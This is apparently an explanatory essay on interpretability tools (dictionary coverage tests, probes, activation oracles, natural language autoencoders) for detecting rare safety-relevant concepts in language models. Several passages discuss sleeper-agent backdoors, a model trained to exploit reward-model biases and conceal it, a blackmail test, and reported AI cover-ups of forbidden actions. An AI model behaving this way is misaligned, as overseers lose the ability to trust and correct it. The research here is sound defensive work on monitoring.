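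A coverage report needs a result for every concept because an average can hide a failure on one of them. Going from complete failure to a perfect match on the missed attribute, purple underparts, would raise an average over 312 attributes by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Benchmarks where the features are known

Researchers know which facts a model needs to track in a board game. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses models trained on records of chess or Othello games. It checks for latents that represent a certain kind of piece on a certain square. There are 768 of these properties in chess and 128 in Othello.

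*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes how to calculate a score called coverage. A latent counts as active when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. For each property, the test finds the highest F1 score that any latent achieves, and coverage is the average of these scores over all properties. Because it is an average, coverage does not give the share of concepts that pass a test. A coverage of 0.5 could mean that half of the properties have a perfect latent and the rest have none, or that the best latent for every property scores 0.5.

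The list of properties can also change what a score means. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the best Othello dictionaries scored only about 0.5. The test divides the total by 192 properties, but the study's evaluation excludes blank squares, which leaves 128 properties and makes 0.667 the highest possible score. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an average of 0.75 over those 128 properties.

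These scores may not carry over to language models. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant difference between Matryoshka and four other designs on chess, although SAEBench showed clear differences on Gemma 2 2B. The averages also combine common positions with rare ones. A builder could group the chess properties by frequency and try a coverage test on them before using it on a language model.

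Synthetic data gives complete control over the features, but the usual scores on it don't measure coverage either. *SynthSAEBench* matches each latent to the true feature with the closest direction, computes precision and recall, and averages over the latents. Chanin included an artificial dictionary containing 4,096 of the 16,384 true features, with exactly the right activations. It scored a perfect 1.0 despite lacking three-quarters of the features. Averaging over the true features instead, and scoring each missing one as zero, would measure coverage.

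Chanin also uses the features outside the dictionary as negative controls. Some tasks are to detect a feature that the dictionary probably lacks, and others are to detect a combination of one feature inside the dictionary and one outside it. A test that finds latents for many of the missing features is too lenient. This check is only approximate for trained dictionaries, because Chanin assumes that a dictionary with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features.

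### An example of a coverage report

Suppose a team wants to know how well a dictionary with a million alive latents covers safety concepts. The team should list the concepts before looking at the dictionary, because concepts taken from explanations of the latents would nearly all be covered. It could draw on usage policies, incident reports and other developers' test results. Each concept needs a definition narrow enough to test, such as "claims to have run a check that it did not run" instead of "dishonesty".

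The team then estimates how often each concept occurs in the dictionary's training text, sorts the list into four frequency groups, and picks 30 concepts at random from each. For every concept, it collects 100 passages that contain it and 100 near-misses, all from different documents. For "claims to have run a check that it did not run", a near-miss could be a true report of a check. The team uses half of the passages to find the best latent and its threshold, and the other half to test that choice.

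This split guards against lucky matches. Suppose each of the million latents fires on a random 10% of passages. About six latents would then perfectly separate five examples from five near-misses by chance, and most of those six would fail on new passages.

The team sets the pass mark in advance. Here, a latent passes if it fires on at least 40 of the 50 new examples and at most 2 of the 50 near-misses. A result of 40 out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of 66–90% for the true sensitivity. A team that wants to be confident that the true sensitivity is at least 80% would need to require 46 out of 50.

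Near-misses do not show how many false alarms the latent would cause in ordinary text. The team can estimate that without labelling more passages:

specificity = sensitivity × concept frequency / latent's firing rate

All three quantities have to be measured per token on the same kind of text. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens and its latent has a sensitivity of 80% but fires once in 100,000 tokens, its specificity is only 8%. The report should list each latent's specificity, since the acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the use.

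Finally, the team repeats the whole procedure with an untrained dictionary of the same size. These invented results show what the report might look like:

| Concept frequency | Concepts with a latent | In the untrained dictionary | Coverage, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 tokens | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 93% (78–99%) |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 70% (51–85%) |
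| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 30% (15–49%) |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 7% (1–22%) |

Overall coverage is 50%, but only because each group has the same number of concepts. With a list of mostly common concepts, the same dictionary's coverage would be near 90%. In the rarest group, two concepts pass with the trained dictionary and one passes with the untrained dictionary. That difference is too small to show that the trained dictionary covers any of these concepts.

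The intervals assume that the concepts are independent. Ten versions of phishing would probably pass or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated concepts. The intervals also apply only to the list the team sampled from. Dangers that nobody thought to list could have much lower coverage.

The team could also test a harmless concept of similar frequency alongside each safety concept. If the harmless concepts passed much more often, rarity would not fully explain the gaps. The model might represent the safety concepts more weakly, or the team might have defined them in a way that doesn't match the model's features.

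### What "no latent found" can mean

Before concluding that a dictionary lacks a concept the model represents, a builder should consider four other explanations:

- **The model may not represent the concept.** If a probe trained on the activations also fails on new examples, the model may have no such feature, or may represent it in a way that a simple classifier cannot read.
- **Several latents may share it.** In that case, a small group can pass even though no single latent does.
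- **A more specific latent may have absorbed part of it.** The general latent will then tend to miss one particular kind of example.
- **The search may have missed it.** More varied examples might reveal a latent that the first search did not consider.

The last problem is likely when a search starts from a single prompt. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) studied how the active latents change when a phrase becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should leave the latents for "shovel" active and add others for the colour. Bolik et al. built 200 sequences of increasingly specific phrases, with up to five adjectives before each noun, and compared the latents active on the noun.

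The active latents changed far more than the meaning did. In a TopK dictionary, some loss is unavoidable because every new active latent displaces another. Bolik and colleagues also found that wide enough dictionaries kept the expected latents on data made of artificial features, so the problem may lie partly in how language models represent phrases. A builder should search with many wordings and contexts rather than rely on the most active latents for one short prompt, as the Claude study did.

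*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly, declined to answer 147, and gave wrong answers to 402. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations because the model states them confidently instead of declining to answer. Kazei then searched a Qwen-Scope dictionary of 32,768 latents for differences between refusals and confabulations, using the activation just before the model began to answer.

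Several latents were associated with refusal. One fired before every refusal, and its direction matched words such as "As", which usually opened the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff…"). On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding this direction to the activation always made the most likely first word one that opens refusals (95% interval for the true rate, 88–100%). Only about a third of the full answers became refusals, so the latent seems to control how the answer begins more than whether the model declines.

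This latent would fail a strict test based only on whether it fires, because it also fired before 49% of the wrong answers. Among refusals and wrong answers together, its specificity was about 43%. It might still pass with a higher threshold, which is a reason to choose the threshold on the search examples instead of counting every value above zero as firing.

Kazei found no comparable latent for confabulation. The latents that were more active before wrong answers concerned the topic, the phrasing of the question or the format of the answer. Kazei suggests that Qwen has no distinct state for confabulation, but answers by default and confabulates when it lacks the fact. A probe can still tell upcoming refusals from upcoming confabulations, but it could do so by detecting refusal alone.

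Other results support this explanation. A probe that predicted whether Qwen would answer correctly was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that saw just the question and its category. Pushing activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change whether answers were correct.

However, the study cannot rule out the alternatives. It looked for individual latents, so it could have missed a combination of latents that represents confabulation. The dictionary came from the base model, not the version that answered the questions, and explained only half of the variance in these activations. The search also covered only one position, and a relevant latent might fire only once the model starts writing a false statement. Kazei warns that failing to find a latent here does not mean there is no signal.

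Repeating the search on Llama 3.2 3B would help separate these explanations. On questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, a probe for correct answers beat classifiers given only the question by about 25 percentage points in Llama, compared with 4 in Qwen. Most of the probe's advantage in Llama remained when Kazei excluded refusals. Llama's activations therefore contain information about whether its answer will be wrong. If a dictionary for Llama also had no latent for wrong answers, the cause would more likely be the dictionary or the search than the model.

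## Detecting a concept that has no latent

A team can detect a concept that the dictionary has missed if they can name it and give examples, because they can train a probe directly on the activations without needing a latent. The worry that a rare concept will go undetected is harder to dismiss when nobody has thought of the concept. Tools that translate activations into text can reveal some of these concepts, but they make mistakes, and reading enough activations to come across a very rare concept takes a lot of work.

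### Training a probe

Building a probe for a named concept takes four steps:

1. Collect passages that contain the concept and similar passages that do not.
2. Run the language model on each passage and record its activation at one layer, often on the last token.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the two groups of activations.
4. Test it on passages that played no part in the fitting.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to single latents. A probe applies it to the whole activation, *x*:

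probability that the concept is present = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *w* contains one fitted weight for each number in the activation, *b* is a fitted offset, and σ again converts the result into a probability. An activation has thousands of numbers, so a probe can almost always separate a few dozen examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The fitting therefore penalises large weights, and only the test in the last step shows whether the probe works.

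An even simpler probe uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as *w*. The refusal direction in Qwen came from 64 pairs of instructions in this way. To see how few examples can be enough, suppose that an activation has *d* = 4,000 numbers, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the concept adds a vector of length *s* = 10. With *n* examples of each kind, the cosine similarity between the probe and the concept's true direction is about:

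*s* / √(*s*² + 2*d*/*n*)

The table also gives the probe's AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it. A probe that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

| Examples of each kind | AUC | Similarity to the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| 64 | above 0.999 | 0.67 |

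Sixteen examples of each kind give almost perfect detection, although about five-sixths of the probe's squared length is noise. A weaker concept needs more examples. If the concept's vector had length 5, sixteen of each kind would give an AUC of only 0.78. Real examples may also share something besides the concept, such as a topic or writing style, and the probe will learn that too.

This calculation may help explain a result in the Claude 3 Sonnet study. Templeton and colleagues built probes from the same few examples they had used to find latents. The probes were harder to interpret than the latents, and most of them failed to steer the model. A direction that is mostly noise can still detect a concept, but adding it to an activation adds mostly noise. A latent's direction is learned from far more text, so it can be less noisy. Dictionaries therefore have an advantage when examples are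 scarce, but only for concepts that have a latent.

### Probes against dictionaries

A 2025 study by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows that a concept can be detected even when no single latent captures it. A linear probe on the activations detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even behind unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the jailbreaks. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did distinctly worse there, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded some of the relevant information.

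A dictionary might still help when labelled data is poor, because its latents narrow down the possible explanations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a basketball player's name or a happy tweet. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 9B. They compared two approaches:

- **Ordinary probes** used the activations directly. The researchers tried logistic regression and four other kinds of classifier.
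- **Dictionary probes** used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two groups of training examples. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents.

For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary probes and once with the dictionary probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the dictionary probes lowered average performance slightly.

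They then made the training data worse by varying the number of examples from 2 to 1,024, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and mislabeling up to half of the examples. For the mislabeling test, which also corrupts the validation data, they compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression. Dictionary probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting.

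Dictionary probes also tended to do worse when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. One cause was that the probes used irrelevant latents. For example, a probe for the phrase "living room" used one latent for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of the probe's eight latents raised its AUC on the changed examples by 0.024.

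Most of these tasks involve fairly common concepts, which a dictionary should capture best. The dictionary's size made little difference. A probe's advantage should be even larger for a concept with no latent. The study does not show how well probes detect very rare safety concepts, which a language model may represent weakly or unusually.

Rarity is still a problem when a probe is in use, because false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they can for a latent. A team can have a slower, more accurate system check the flagged replies, but this works only if the probe has already filtered out most of the honest ones.

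### Known concepts without examples

If a team can name a concept but has no examples, a language model can often write some, but invented stories may be a poor substitute for real cases of behaviour such as the model's own deception. Training a probe on a more general contrast sometimes works. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built probes for Anthropic's sleeper agents from pairs of generic questions and answers, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. These probes predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when the backdoored behaviour would appear. The result may not hold for a model that became deceptive on its own, because the artificial training could have made the behaviour unusually easy to detect.

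Another option is to look for a neuron that responds to the concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons in open-weight models by examining the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and their contributions to the model's output. The neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at finding harmful text, but a classifier trained on labelled data usually did better still. Neurons exist without a dictionary, so the dictionary's frequency threshold does not apply to them. But a search based on the passages that activate each neuron can miss a concept that is absent from those passages.

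### Concepts nobody has named

A probe requires someone to have thought of the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that dictionaries are most useful when no one can specify the concept in advance. In their account, the negative results come from tasks that involve a known concept, such as detecting it or steering a model towards it. They find the successes in tasks that aim to discover unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that attract readers. Researchers also discovered this way that Claude plans a rhyme before writing the line that contains it.

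They give two reasons for the difference. First, a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original activation, which puts a dictionary at a disadvantage in detection. Second, an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. Once researchers have used it to find a candidate concept, they can label the data for that concept directly to check whether it is right, and they no longer need the latent.

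This suggests using a dictionary to find a concept and a probe to monitor it. For example, a latent for internal conflict was active when Claude falsely agreed to forget a word. A team that noticed this could have collected similar cases and trained a probe on them.

However, an unknown concept can be common. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher cannot say in advance that it answers their question, however familiar it is. Surprise is unknown in this sense to someone who does not yet know that it makes people click on headlines, but it is common enough for even a small dictionary to have a latent for it. The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains why dictionaries lose to probes in detection, but it does not solve the frequency problem. If a concept is both unknown and very rare, the dictionary probably has no latent for it and nobody can train a probe.

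The team has a better chance of detecting the concept if it has transcripts of misbehaviour in which the concept is common. Adding them to the dictionary's training text could produce a latent for the concept before anyone has named it. Without such transcripts, the team needs a method that does not require a separate unit for every concept.

### Asking questions about activations

One such method trains a language model to read activations and answer questions about them. Nobody has a large collection of activations with correct descriptions, so *LatentQA*, an early version of the method, generated questions and answers automatically. For instance, if a model is instructed to talk about quantum mechanics, a question about what it will discuss has a known answer.

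*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to a wider range of tasks. An **activation oracle** is a copy of the language model with some extra trained weights. It receives activations in place of some of the words in its prompt, along with a question in plain English. Training used about a million examples (65 million tokens) and took only 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The oracles can also read activations from fine-tuned versions of the same model without further training.

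Researchers can ask an oracle about a concept without collecting examples of it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They tried the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

Oracles have several weaknesses:

- **Guessing from the text.** An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. A correct answer then does not show that the model itself had drawn the same conclusion.
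- **Vague answers.** *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of open oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.
- **Blind spots.** An activation may contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) treats these as separate questions and studies fine-tuned oracles that are blind to particular concepts.

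An oracle also depends on its user to ask the right question. That makes it more useful for known concepts than for unknown ones.

### Explanations without a question

A **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser, V, turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor, R, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimises:

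loss = ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

NLAs resemble sparse autoencoders with sentences in place of latents. The loss doesn't require the sentences to make sense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. After this training, the NLAs explained about 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded explanations that led to accurate reconstructions, raised this to 60–80%.

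The best evidence that an NLA can find what a dictionary misses comes from an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic trained this model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes.

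The team trained an NLA and a dictionary on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. The dictionary had latents for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but auditors did not find one for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's explanations mentioned that idea, and sometimes even the fictional Oxford study in the documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the NLA and no access to the model's training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

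This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

NLA explanations also include invented details. One explanation of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but a claim about what a model secretly believes is much harder to check, so they look for independent evidence before trusting it.

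An NLA may be unable to express some information. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even when a probe or another mechanistic method can detect the trigger. The absence of a danger from an NLA's output is therefore weak evidence that the danger does not exist.

Simpler tools read out single words from an activation. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version of one such tool, its Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how small changes in an activation affect the model's later computation, and uses the average effect to list the tokens that the activation represents. It doesn't need a latent for each concept, but a sentence expresses a concept such as "hiding a failed check from the user" more naturally than a list of tokens does.

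### Whether text tools escape the frequency limit

A dictionary needs a separate latent, or a recognisable combination of latents, for each concept. Text tools avoid this limit because they use a language model, which can describe a new concept with words it already knows. The language model also starts with everything the original model learned, so its own training does not have to teach it each concept from scratch.

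Any ability oracles have to describe very rare concepts must come from generalisation, because their training text is too small to include most of those concepts. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has only about a 6% chance of appearing in 65 million tokens. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) was trained on just 22.6 million tokens, over a third of which were for predicting ordinary web text.

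The audit shows that a text tool such as the NLA can describe a concept missing from its own training text, but it is a favourable case. Reward-model bias was absent from the NLA's training text, yet the misaligned model had been trained on many documents about it and then trained to exploit it. The NLA also started as a copy of that model. The audit therefore does not show that the tool can describe a concept that was also rare in the language model's training.

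Like a dictionary's loss, an NLA's loss is averaged over activations, so describing a rare concept well reduces it only slightly. Unlike in a dictionary, the same weights produce every explanation, so improvements on common concepts may help with rare ones. A weakly represented concept could still be left out, since each explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and mentioning the concept would barely improve the reconstruction. Whether an NLA mentions a concept may therefore depend more on how strongly the concept is represented than on how often it occurs, although the NLA evaluations do not separate the two.

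A concept's frequency still matters with an NLA, because the NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation. This makes it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. To have a 95% chance of including a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, a team would have to translate about 3 million random activations, producing 1.5 billion tokens of explanations. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the total would be 1.5 trillion.

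Sampling can miss a concept even in a transcript that contains it. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 random tokens from each response. Suspicion of being tested showed up less often in their NLA's translations than in Claude's explicit statements, apparently because those statements took up only a small part of each response. If a thought is present on 10 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

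A team can reduce the work by choosing which activations to translate. It could start with those from just before an unusual action, or those that a dictionary reconstructs badly, since a feature with no latent contributes to the reconstruction error. Both choices would also select many activations that contain nothing dangerous.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had moved away from its long-term effort to explain neural networks completely and now favours work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Full explanation has proved difficult, and translating activations into text is showing more promise. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable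 enough to be a primary defence.

The change is happening partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of its thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Incidents such as AI systems attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions have added to the urgency.

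Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both decisions make it less likely that these companies will soon pay for a dictionary with billions of latents, though neither is evidence about how many rare concepts dictionaries contain. A builder should therefore plan to combine smaller dictionaries with other methods.

### Choosing a method

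The right method depends on whether the team can name the concept and whether they have examples of it. If they can't name it, the examples are transcripts of suspicious behaviour whose cause nobody understands.

| Concept | Examples | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Available | Train a probe, and test it on near-misses and in new settings | The probe learns something else that the examples share |
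| Known | None | Have a language model write examples for a probe; also try existing latents, neurons or an activation oracle | Written examples differ from real cases |
| Unknown | Available | Compare active latents in suspicious and normal transcripts, and read NLA explanations of key moments; then name the concept and train a probe | The dictionary has no latent for the cause, or the NLA invents one |
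| Unknown | None | Search varied transcripts with a dictionary, and translate a sample of activations with an NLA | A rare concept never appears in the sample, or nobody recognises it |
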